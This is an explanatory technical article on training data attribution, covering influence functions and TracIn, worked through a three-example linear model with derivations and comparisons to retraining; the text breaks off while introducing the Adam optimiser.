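# Influence functions and TracIn: what they estimate and how well they predict changes in a model's outputs

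## What does it mean to trace a prediction to its training data?

Training data attribution scores the examples in a model's training set by their effect on one chosen output of the trained model, such as an image classifier's label for a photograph or the probability a language model gives to a sentence. People use the scores to find mislabelled examples and to work out why a model made a particular mistake. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the idea back before deep learning to the study of linear regression, where one outlier can pull a fitted line far away from all the other points. Influence functions and TracIn have shaped the modern version. Influence functions use calculus at the end of training to estimate the effect of removing an example, while TracIn adds up the effects of the training steps that used it. Feature attribution is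 a separate task that scores the parts of an input, such as pixels or words, instead of the training examples, according to the definitions in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025).

### A model small enough to refit by hand

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them, but the model used here has one, w, and its output for an input x is f(x) = wx. Training means choosing the parameters to fit a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with a target. The examples here are A = (1, 1), B = (2, 2) and C = (1, 4). A and B lie on the line y = x, and C is well above it.

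The loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. For one example it is ½(wx − y)², half the squared difference between output and target, and the training loss is the sum of these losses over A, B and C. The query is the input whose prediction we want to explain, here x = 1. The predicted label is "yes" when f(1) exceeds 1.05 and "no" otherwise. The margin is how far the model's output favors the correct label over the others. If "yes" is correct, the margin is f(1) − 1.05, and the predicted label changes when the margin crosses zero.

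For a model this small, the value of w that minimises the loss can be calculated directly by dividing the sum of x times y over the examples by the sum of x². For all three examples this gives 9/6, or 1.5. Refitting w with each example left out in turn takes three more divisions. The change in the query's output after each refit is the omitted example's leave-one-out effect.

| Examples in the fit | w, and so f(1) | Leave-one-out effect | Margin | Answer |
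|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.5 | | 0.45 | yes |
| without A | 1.6 | +0.1 | 0.55 | yes |
| without B | 2.5 | +1.0 | 1.45 | yes |
| without C | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.05 | no |

Removing C turns "yes" into "no", even though removing B moves the output twice as far.

Deep networks have no such formula, so training has to approach a good fit in small steps. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Stochastic gradient descent draws a few examples at random (a minibatch), computes the gradient of their loss, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats with a new minibatch. The learning rate controls the size of each step. Engineers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

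For the one-parameter model, the gradient on a single example is x(wx − y). Suppose training starts at w = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per minibatch. The gradient on A is −1, so the first update raises w to 0.1. An update on B then raises it to 0.46, and one on C raises it to 0.814, completing one pass through the data. Many more passes, with a slowly shrinking learning rate, would bring w to 1.5.

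### Two questions about one example

Tracing a prediction to its training data means asking how the prediction would change if someone removed an example and trained the model again. Koh and Liang (2017) built *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* around this question, and most later work has kept it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) still defines the field this way, but also allows changing an example's weight instead of removing it. In the table, removing A and retraining raises the output from 1.5 to 1.6.

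We can also ask how the updates that used the example changed the prediction during the actual training run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn to answer this tracing question. In the short run above, the update on A raised f(1) from 0 to 0.1.

A kept the output lower by the first account and raised it by the second. Both are correct, because the direction of A's effect changed during training. When w was 0, the model's output was below A's target of 1, so fitting A raised the output. At the final fit of 1.5, the output is above that target, so fitting A more closely would lower it.

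Which question is better depends on how the answer will be used. Someone deciding whether to delete an example needs the removal question. But its answers can mislead when the data contain copies, as Garima and colleagues point out. With a second copy of C in the toy data, the fit becomes 13/7, about 1.86. Deleting either copy lowers w to 1.5, which is still a "yes", but deleting both changes the answer to "no". Neither copy seems to matter to the label when removed alone, even though together they decide it. Tracing avoids this problem because it credits each copy for its own updates.

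Tracing has its own weakness, because the credit an example gets depends on when it appears in training. If the pass runs B, C, A instead of A, B, C, the update on A adds 0.024 to the output instead of 0.1. The same thing happens in practice. *f-INE* (2025) compares two orderings of one data set and finds that an example that scores high when it comes early scores much lower when it comes late. Later updates can also undo earlier ones, and a running total of each step's immediate effect does not show how much of that effect remains.

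In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a measure that falls between the two questions. They drop an example from a single update, replay the rest of the recorded run exactly as it was, and call the resulting change in loss the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. In the A, B, C run, w ends the pass at 0.814 with the update on A and at 0.76 without it. The update added 0.1 to w, and 0.054 of that remained two steps later.

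### Three choices that give a score its meaning

To answer "How much did C matter?", we must first specify the quantity to measure, the change to the data, and the training procedure that follows the change. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) describe these choices by treating machine learning as a pipeline in which one chooses a dataset, trains a model on it and measures something about the result. An attribution method predicts the measurement from the choice of dataset, without training a model on it.

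The first choice is what to measure. Common options are the loss on the query, the margin, and the predicted label, and they can rank the same training examples differently. Suppose the query's true value is 2. Removing B moves the output from 1.5 to 2.5, the largest change of the three examples, but the loss stays at 0.125 because both outputs are 0.5 away from the true value. The label also stays the same. Removing C raises the loss to 0.5 and flips the label. C therefore matters most by loss or label, even though removing B changes the output most.

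Predicted labels are also hard to study with gradients because they change abruptly, whereas a loss or a margin responds smoothly to small changes in the parameters. Researchers who care about labels therefore tend to compute scores for a smooth quantity and check the label by retraining. In one such test, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) starts with queries that the model classifies correctly, removes the training examples with the highest scores, retrains with three different random seeds, and records whether the query is now misclassified on average.

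The sign of a score also depends on the measurement. From here on, a positive score means the example lowered the query's loss. Garima and colleagues call an example with a positive score a proponent and one with a negative score an opponent. With a target of 2, removal makes C a proponent with a score of 0.375 and A an opponent with a score of −0.045, while B scores zero. Tracing makes A a proponent for its first update, which lowered the query's loss from 2 to 1.805. Some papers use the opposite sign. Koh and Liang measure how the loss changes when an example gets more weight, so a positive score means the example is harmful. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), uses the same convention. If the measurement is an output or a margin, the meaning of a positive score needs to be stated separately.

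Removing an example is the most familiar change to the data, but an example can also be reweighted or edited. Halving C's weight in the training loss gives a fit of 1.27, and correcting its target from 4 to 2 gives 1.17. Both fits still give a "yes"; only deleting C changes the answer to "no". Someone who suspects that C is a typing error would presumably rather correct it than delete it, so a score for deletion would estimate the effect of the wrong change. Koh and Liang derived a separate estimate for edits to an example. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares these kinds of changes in language models. It selects influential examples, then deletes, upweights or rewrites them and tracks the effects through training.

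The training procedure is the easiest choice to overlook, but it can change even the sign of a deletion's effect. In the toy data, removing A raises the output for a query by 0.1 if the model is fit to convergence. If training is a single pass through the data, removing A lowers the output for the same query by 0.054, compared with a single pass that includes A.

Training a deep network usually starts from random parameters and visits the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data give two different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict how a change in the data shifts the whole distribution of outputs across runs. An example might barely move the average output and still make the outputs much more spread out. Ilyas and Engstrom instead hold the starting parameters and the order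 of the data fixed and ask how this particular model would have differed. Any difference in the output must then come from the data, so a perfect prediction is at least possible. If each retraining uses a new random seed, some of the variation comes from the seed, and no attribution method can predict it.

Often the person asking cannot rerun training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) considers this case. Someone who has downloaded a finished model can train it a little further, once with the example in the data and once without, and compare the results. The comparison measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which Wei and colleagues explicitly say is a different question from what the example contributed in the original run. They also note that retraining from scratch gives information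 about the training algorithm, whereas checkpoints give information about one path through training.

### The cost of an exact answer

Three refits answer the removal question for the toy data. A data set of n examples needs n refits, and even one takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give unusually detailed figures in *Olmo 3*, their report on a family of open language models. Their pretraining mix holds 3.87 billion documents. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days before the final tuning stages, on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, and they put the cost of the whole process at $2.75 million. Repeating those 47 days once per document would occupy the same cluster for roughly 500 million years. Answering the tracing question takes less computation because the training run has already happened, but it requires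 a record of that run. Ettinger and colleagues published their intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can do some tracing.

Measuring the exact effect of leaving out one training example takes a lot of computation, even for models that are small by current standards. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a leave-one-out experiment on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The training set has only 1,024 text sequences, and the experiment removes 50 of them, one at a time. To average out the randomness of training, it uses 50 seeds. Each seed needs one run on the full data and 50 runs with a sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Runs with the same seed share their starting parameters and order of minibatches, and the minibatch that loses a sequence shrinks from eight sequences to seven so that later minibatches stay the same. *dattri-LLM* (2026) works with models of up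 to 7 billion parameters. It trains them further on 512 short sequences and, for 50 of those sequences, repeats the training with that sequence left out. For most examples in most models, the true leave-one-out effect is therefore unknown and has to be estimated.

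## How do influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example?

An influence function calculates the rate at which the trained parameters would start to change if a training example's weight in the training loss changed slightly. It then uses that rate to estimate the effect of removing the example. The calculation uses only the finished model and its training data, so it doesn't require training a second model.

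### Origins in robust statistics

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few bad data points can distort a result. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, worked with "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", where an estimator is any rule that turns data into a number. The mean and the median are both estimators, but one extreme value can shift the mean by any amount while barely moving the median.

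Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far deleting a single data point moves the fitted coefficients. Analysts at the time mostly looked for points far from the fitted line, and the two methods can pick out different points. In a data set on employment from 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 lies furthest from the fit once each distance is divided by its standard error, but deleting 1951 moves the coefficients much more. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

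Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended the analysis to groups of points. The data sets were tiny by later standards. Koh and Liang mention one from that paper with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang took their formula from the statisticians. They contributed a way to compute it without writing out the huge matrix it contains, and they tried it on neural networks.

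### The derivation

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples. Now give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise this sum. The model we already have is θ(0). Since z has a weight of 1/n in the average, setting ε to −1/n removes it, and θ(−1/n) is the model we would get by retraining without z. We want to estimate θ(−1/n) using only what we can measure at θ(0).

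Treating θ(ε) as a function already assumes that there is exactly one best set of parameters for each ε. Koh and Liang therefore assume that the training loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. At that point the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters.

This condition holds at ε = 0 only if training has converged. Suppose training of the one-parameter model stops at w = 1.4 instead of 1.5. Refitting without C then takes w to 1.0, a change of −0.4, which is the sum of −0.5 from removing C and +0.1 from finishing the training. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, the contribution from unfinished training is roughly the same whichever example is removed, so it has little effect on comparisons between examples.

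The next step is to differentiate the condition with respect to ε:

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] θ′(ε) + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Here θ′(ε) is the rate at which the best parameters move as z gains weight. The symbol ∇² denotes a matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. For the training loss at θ(0), this matrix is the Hessian, H. Setting ε to 0 leaves H θ′(0) = −∇L(z, θ(0)), and so

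θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

Solving for θ′(0) requires H to have an inverse. It does if the loss curves upwards in every direction, which makes H positive definite. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive the same formula using the implicit function theorem. Under a slightly stronger convexity assumption, the theorem also guarantees that θ′(0) exists.

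Removing z means moving ε by −1/n. Following the slope for that distance gives

θ(−1/n) − θ(0) ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

The approximation assumes that the change is small, because a slope measured at ε = 0 describes the curve only near that point. Finally, the chain rule converts the change in the parameters into a change in the loss on the query q:

influence score = (1/n) ∇L(q, θ(0))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ(0)).

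The score is positive when removing z would raise the query's loss, which makes z a proponent.

Without H⁻¹, the formula would only compare the gradients of the two examples. Koh and Liang show why that is not enough, using a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Many training 7s raise the loss on a test 7, but the simplified score makes every training 7 a proponent and every 1 an opponent, because pixel values are never negative and so any two images overlap at least a little. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by including the effect of the rest of the data. If the other examples vary little in some direction, moving the parameters that way barely changes their loss, so an example that pushes in that direction has a large influence.

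### Estimates for the three-example model

In the toy data, H is the average of x², which is 6/3 = 2. At the fit of w = 1.5, the gradient on C is −2.5, so the estimated change in w from removing C is −2.5/(3 × 2) = −0.417. Since f(1) = w, that is also the estimated change in the query's output. The true change is −0.5. For B the gradient is 2, so the estimate is 2/(3 × 2) = 0.333, a third of the true change of 1.0.

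Because of these errors, the estimate gives the wrong label when C is removed. The estimated output is 1.083, just above the threshold of 1.05, so the predicted label stays "yes". Refitting without C gives an output of 1.0, which changes the label to "no". The estimates also rank C above B, the reverse of the true order.

This happens because the formula uses the curvature of the full training loss, which includes the removed example's contribution. The curvature summed over the data is 6, and B contributes 4 of that. Removing B leaves a curvature of 2, so w has to move three times as far as the formula predicts to bring the gradient back to zero.

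An example's leverage is its share of the total curvature, which is 1/6 for A, 4/6 for B and 1/6 for C. Dividing an example's influence estimate by one minus its leverage replaces the total curvature in the estimate with the curvature left after removing the example.

| Example removed | Influence estimate for f(1) | Leverage | Estimate ÷ (1 − leverage) | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
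| A | +0.083 | 1/6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | +0.333 | 4/6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| C | −0.417 | 1/6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The corrected values are exact because squared error in a linear model is a parabola, so its curvature is the same everywhere. Dividing the gradient by the new curvature, which is called a Newton step, therefore gives the exact step to the new minimum. On a loss that is not a parabola, a Newton step lands near the minimum but usually not on it.

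Cook used the same correction for regressions with several coefficients. The leverage of example i is xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ, where xᵢ holds the example's inputs and X is the table of all inputs, with one row per example. With n examples, an analyst can find the exact effect of deleting each one by running a single regression instead of n + 1. The correction fails when an example has a leverage of 1, because the remaining examples don't determine all the coefficients.

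We can check this explanation by editing a target instead of removing an example. Koh and Liang estimate the effect of an edit by moving weight from the original example to the edited one, which replaces the example's gradient in the formula with the difference between the two gradients. Correcting C's target from 4 to 2 changes its gradient from −2.5 to −0.5. The estimated change in w is then −2/6, which gives a fit of 1.17, the same as refitting. The plain formula is exact here because the edit doesn't change x, so the curvature stays the same.

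The chain-rule step can add its own error. Suppose again that the query's true value is 2. The slope of the query's loss at the current fit is −0.5, so the estimated change in loss from removing B is −0.5 × 0.333 = −0.167, but the true change is zero. Correcting for leverage worsens the estimate to −0.5, because the straight-line approximation then extends further below the minimum of the loss curve. Computing the query's loss directly at the corrected parameters avoids this error.

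### When the Hessian has no inverse

The formula fails if the loss has even one flat direction. Suppose we split the toy model's parameter in two, so that f(x) = (w + v)x. Every pair with w + v = 1.5 fits the data equally well, so there is no unique optimum and H has no inverse. Models with more parameters than examples generally have many flat directions. In a neural network, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions, especially if training stopped early.

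The simplest repair is damping, which adds a small positive constant λ to every diagonal entry of H and so gives the flat directions a little curvature. For the split model with λ = 0.01, the estimated effect of removing C on f(1) is −0.416, almost the same as the −0.417 from the original model. The individual values of w and v are arbitrary, but the output depends only on their sum, which the data determine. Too much damping distorts the estimate, which shrinks to −0.333 with λ = 1.

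If the loss curves downwards, λ has to be large enough to outweigh the steepest negative curvature. Another option is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which removes the negative curvature. A network's training loss is curved both because the loss is a curved function of the network's outputs and because the outputs are a curved function of its parameters. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the first kind of curvature, as if the outputs were linear in the parameters. It is the average over the training examples of JᵀH_yJ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and H_y contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The toy model is already linear, so its Gauss–Newton matrix equals its Hessian.

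Bae and colleagues explain that this matrix never has negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, both meet that condition. The matrix can still be flat in some directions, so Zhu and Cangelosi add damping to it as well in their review. According to Bae and colleagues, damping also changes what the estimate measures, which is one reason influence functions often disagree with retraining in deep networks.

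### Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining

In 2017 Koh and Liang tested the formula against leave-one-out retraining. They began with a ten-class logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, positive or negative. Then they retrained the model 500 times, leaving out a different one of these images each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

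This was a favorable case for the formula. Koh and Liang used L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, which gives logistic regression a single optimum. They also had about seven images per parameter, so a typical image probably had little leverage.

Their second test deliberately broke the assumptions. They trained a small convolutional network (a neural network designed for images) with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST training set. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps; another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping with λ = 0.01. They removed the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence one at a time, each time continuing training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

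That result encouraged people to use influence functions on neural networks, but it shows less than it might seem to. Continuing from the trained parameters keeps the new model close to the old one, where a slope is most likely to be accurate. Training again from random parameters is a harder test. A high correlation is also little evidence that the estimates are the right size, because estimates that are all half as large as the true changes would correlate perfectly with them. The experiment also retrained only for the images with the highest estimates, so it could not find influential images that the formula had missed. In the toy data, testing only the top-ranked example, C, would not reveal that B matters more to the output.

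Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, whose hinge loss lacks the second derivatives that the derivation needs. The hinge loss falls in a straight line to zero, then stays there after a sharp corner. The second derivative is zero on either side of the corner, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to it. The influence estimates were much too large. Koh and Liang then kept the trained model but computed influence with a smooth curve that closely follows the hinge. For the 100 most influential training points, the correlation between the estimated and true changes was 0.95 with this curve and 0.91 with a rounder one.

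### Rescaled influence functions

The toy example B has high leverage because there are only three examples. In large models, high leverage can come from the number of parameters instead. For ordinary linear regression, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, as 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6 add up to 1. With 10,000 examples and 10 parameters, the average leverage is 0.001, and the correction hardly matters. If the same model had 5,000 parameters, the average would be 0.5, and a typical influence estimate would be only about half the true change.

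Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) apply the leverage correction to modern data attribution in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. Their score for an example uses the Hessian of the loss without that example, so it is a Newton step towards the leave-one-out model. In logistic regression, this again means dividing the ordinary influence estimate by one minus a leverage. The leverage is now p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the model's predicted probability for the example and H is the Hessian of the summed loss. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so a confidently predicted example has little leverage unless its input is extreme. The correction takes little extra computation once H⁻¹ is available.

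Rubinstein and Hopkins credit Daryl Pregibon with observing in 1981 that one Newton step predicts very well how removing a single example changes a logistic regression. Their new idea is to add up the corrected scores to predict the effect of removing a group of examples. Most of their experiments remove 0.1% to 5% of the training data.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared ordinary and rescaled influence estimates with the results of refitting logistic regressions on five data sets of images, emails and sounds. One of them, a set of dog and fish photographs, has 1,800 examples with 2,048 features each, so the model has more parameters than examples. Across the five data sets, the rescaled estimates mostly matched the results of refitting, while the ordinary estimates were usually too small. Two further experiments support leverage as the explanation. On a large set of film reviews, the two methods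 agreed, but the ordinary estimates got worse as the number of reviews was cut without changing the number of parameters. On the dog and fish photographs, the two methods agreed again under strong regularisation. The penalty adds curvature that doesn't depend on which examples are removed, so each example contributes a smaller share of the total.

They also tested the removal of single examples. They gave a test image the wrong label, added it to the training data for a classifier of trucks and automobiles, and estimated how much removing it would change the model's output for that same image. The ordinary estimates were again too small, and the rescaled ones were much closer to the actual change. Someone using ordinary influence functions to search for corrupted data could therefore underestimate the effects of the examples they most need to find.

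The correction also helps explain why ordinary influence scores can be useful even when their size is wrong. If all examples have similar leverage, every estimate is too small by about the same factor, so the ranking is still right. When leverage varies, as it does between B and C, the ranking can be wrong too. Rubinstein and Hopkins found such a case in a data set of cat and dog images, where the order of the ordinary estimates for different groups was unreliable.

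Rescaling makes the estimates exact only for linear regression, because the curvature of other losses changes as the parameters move. On the sound recordings, even the rescaled estimates were visibly off. The method still needs the inverse of the Hessian, which is impractical to compute exactly for a very large model. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it only on logistic regression, which they trained under a strict stopping rule to make sure it reached its single optimum.

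## How does TracIn divide a prediction among training updates?

TracIn follows the query's loss through a training run and attributes each change to the training example used for that update. Garima and colleagues based the method on the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the difference between a function's values at two points equals the sum of its small changes along a path between them. Here the function is the query's loss, and the path is the one the parameters took during training.

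### The idealised score

Suppose each update uses a single example. Let θₜ be the parameters before update t and θₜ₊₁ the parameters after it. The idealised score of training example z for query q is the sum of

L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁)

over all the updates that used z.

Garima and colleagues prove that the scores of all the training examples add up to the query's loss before training minus its loss afterwards. The loss after one update is also the loss before the next, so the intermediate values cancel when the changes are summed. Influence functions don't divide up a comparable total. At the optimum, the training gradients add up to zero, so the influence estimates for the toy data (0.083, 0.333 and −0.417) do too.

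The idealised score is hard to use in practice because computing it requires knowing the query during training or saving the parameters at every step. It also requires each update to use a single example, whereas real training uses minibatches.

### From losses to gradients

The first approximation replaces the change in the query's loss with a slope. For a small step,

L(q, θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(q, θₜ) + ∇L(q, θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ),

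where the dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Stochastic gradient descent changes the parameters by −ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ), where ηₜ is the learning rate. The query's loss therefore falls by about

ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

Adding this up over the updates that used z gives the score that Garima and colleagues call TracIn. The score is large when the steps that reduce the loss on z also reduce the loss on the query.

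The table applies this to the A, B, C run, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the query's true value again set to 2.

| Update | f(1) afterwards | Rise in f(1) | Fall in the query's loss | First-order estimate of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| C | 0.814 | 0.354 | 0.483 | 0.545 |
| Total | | 0.814 | 1.297 | 1.429 |

The idealised scores add up exactly, but the first-order total is 10% too high. The query's loss gets flatter as the output approaches 2, while the first-order estimate uses only the slope at the start of each step. The error in each step grows with the square of the step's length, so a lower learning rate would reduce it. If we measure f(1) instead of the loss, the estimates are exact because f(1) is linear in w.

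### Minibatches and checkpoints

The idealised score cannot divide a minibatch's effect among its examples. Because the loss is curved, the effect of one example's gradient depends on how far the others have already moved the parameters. The first-order version ignores this curvature, so each example's contribution can be calculated separately. A minibatch update follows the average of its examples' gradients, so in a batch of b examples, each one's score is the learning rate times its own dot product, divided by b.

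If A, B and C share a single batch at w = 0, their gradients are −1, −4 and −4, which average −3. The update raises w to 0.3. A accounts for 0.033 of that rise, and B and C account for 0.133 each.

This version still needs the parameters at every step. TracInCP, the version most people use, needs only saved checkpoints. Its score is

Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ),

where θᵢ now stands for the parameters at checkpoint i. The derivation assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant there. It then treats every one of those visits as if it had happened at the next checkpoint.

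This approximation can be poor when the parameters move a long way between checkpoints. Suppose we save only the end of the toy run, at w = 0.814. TracInCP then estimates that A, B and C raised f(1) by 0.019, 0.074 and 0.319. The total is about half the true rise, and the estimate for C is far larger than the one for B, although B raised the output slightly more. By the end of the pass the model nearly fits A and B, so their gradients have become small.

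Scoring every example at the same checkpoints also has the advantage that TracInCP always gives identical examples the same score. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that TracIn can give them scores that differ by orders of magnitude, just because training visited them at different times. Garima and colleagues consider TracInCP's approach an improvement on the idealised definition, since the order of the data would change in another run. TracInCP can also score an example from outside the training set, by estimating the effect it would have had if training had visited it at the checkpoints.

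*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) notes that, at one checkpoint, the TracInCP formula is an influence function without the inverse Hessian. The same simplified gradient comparison made every training 7 a proponent in Koh and Liang's digit experiment. Leaving out the inverse Hessian saves a lot of computation, but TracInCP still needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. For ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs, Garima and colleagues used three checkpoints and only the network's last layer. They also compressed each gradient to 1,472 numbers with a random projection, which preserves dot products on average.

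### The original tests

Garima and colleagues checked the slope approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that classifies MNIST digits. For 100 test images, they compared the estimated change in loss at each update with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the approximation works for a minibatch as a whole, but it doesn't test how the formula divides the estimated change among the examples in the minibatch.

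"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" also compares TracInCP with the step-by-step version. TracInCP agreed better with that version when it used a single checkpoint from the middle of training than when it used only the final checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling quickly.

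The best-known test is a search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Garima and colleagues first trained a network on the correct labels. They then replaced the labels of 10% of the training images, giving each image the wrong class that this network considered most likely. After training on the altered data, they ranked every training image by its estimated effect on its own loss. The first 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. The first 20% contained less than 50% of them in the rankings from influence functions and from representer points, a method that splits an output into contributions from training examples at the last layer.

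The comparison used only the last layer for influence functions, because the Hessian of the whole network required too much computation, and it restricted TracInCP in the same way. More importantly, when an example is its own query, the dot product is the squared length of its gradient, so TracInCP ranks images by the size of their gradients over training. A wrong label tends to produce a large gradient, so the ranking is useful for finding labelling errors, but success at this task is little evidence that the scores are right when the query is a different image.

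### Credit is not the effect of removal

Leaving A out of the toy run lowers the output by only 0.054, although TracIn credits A with 0.1. Without A, the model's output is further from the targets of B and C when it trains on them, so their gradients are larger. B's update then adds 0.4 instead of 0.36, and C's adds 0.36 instead of 0.354. Together, these increases offset 0.046 of the 0.1 lost by removing A.

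TracIn leaves out how later updates would respond to a change in an earlier one, because it takes every later update as it happened. Methods that differentiate through the whole training run include this response. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* also finds a problem with how TracIn models the training trajectory, even though the method seems to take the trajectory into account.

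The gap can become much larger in a long run. If the toy training continues with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, w soon ends every pass at about 1.58. Each further pass adds +0.27 to C's credit, −0.21 to B's and −0.06 to A's. These cancel, so the output is the same after each pass while the individual credits keep growing. After a hundred passes C's credit is about 27, yet retraining without C lowers the output by only 0.58. The gap grows less in networks that fit all their training data, since their gradients shrink towards zero.

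Garima and colleagues still prefer tracing when the data contain duplicates, because leave-one-out scores can make them look unimportant. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) also contrasts removal with TracIn, which it describes as a measure of the "actual work done during the training process".

Copies of an example expose a weakness of leave-one-out scores, but credit within one run doesn't measure the effect of removal either. Suppose one pass visits C, a second copy of C, then A and B. The copies raise the output by 0.4 and 0.36, a total of 0.76, but rerunning the pass without either copy lowers the final output by 0.41. Someone who wants to know the copies' combined effect should estimate the effect of removing both, which neither leave-one-out scores nor TracIn scores provide.

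### Interactions within a batch

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) divides each minibatch's effect using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for sharing a group's winnings. Each player's share is a weighted average of what that player adds to every possible subset of the others. Earlier researchers had applied the rule to whole datasets, which requires retraining on many subsets. Wang and colleagues apply it to one update at a time, asking how the query's loss would have changed if only some of the batch's examples had contributed to the step.

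If a slope approximates the query's loss, every member adds the same amount to every subset, and the Shapley value is exactly the TracIn score. A second-order version includes the curvature of the query's loss. With the learning rate η absorbing the division by batch size, the credit for z in one update is

η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z) − ½η² ∇L(z)ᵀ H_q G,

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss and G is the sum of the gradients in the batch. The second term shrinks the credit when other members push the same way as z.

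For the batch of A, B and C at w = 0, the first-order credits are 0.067, 0.267 and 0.267, which add up to 0.6, but the query's loss falls by 0.555. The second-order credits are 0.062, 0.247 and 0.247, and their total is exactly right because the loss is a parabola. For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order estimate of the loss change at a step was usually within 10% of the actual change, and the second-order estimate within 4%.

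The second-order term also lowers the credit given to copies, but only when they fall in the same batch. It may make little difference in practice. Wang and colleagues rewrote a training passage, used the rewritten version as the query, and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. When the query was a heavy paraphrase, the original's average rank was 32.3 with the first-order score and 32 with the second-order score. When the query was a new text on a similar topic, the ranks were 146 and 142. The second-order version roughly doubled the training time.

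The first-order version adds almost nothing to the training time because it uses a shortcut to compute the dot products. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of two smaller lists of numbers, the layer's input and the error signal sent back through the network. The dot product of two gradients is therefore the product of two much smaller dot products. If the query is added to the batch, one backward pass supplies all the necessary numbers. The method then doesn't need checkpoints or have to be restricted to the last layer, but the query has to be available before training starts.

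Wang and colleagues also used the scores to filter training data. About 16% of the texts in their training sample had negative second-order scores for a held-out validation set. When they removed those texts and trained GPT-2 again, it reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering with influence functions worked nearly as well. The result suggests that the scores can identify a large group of unhelpful texts, which is easier than predicting the effect of removing any one of them. The Shapley calculation still starts each update from the recorded parameters, so in the A, B, C run it credits A with 0.1, not 0.054.

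### Training with Adam

The TracIn formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most modern networks train with Adam. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares. It moves the parameter by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. A parameter with consistently large gradients therefore doesn't take proportionally large steps.

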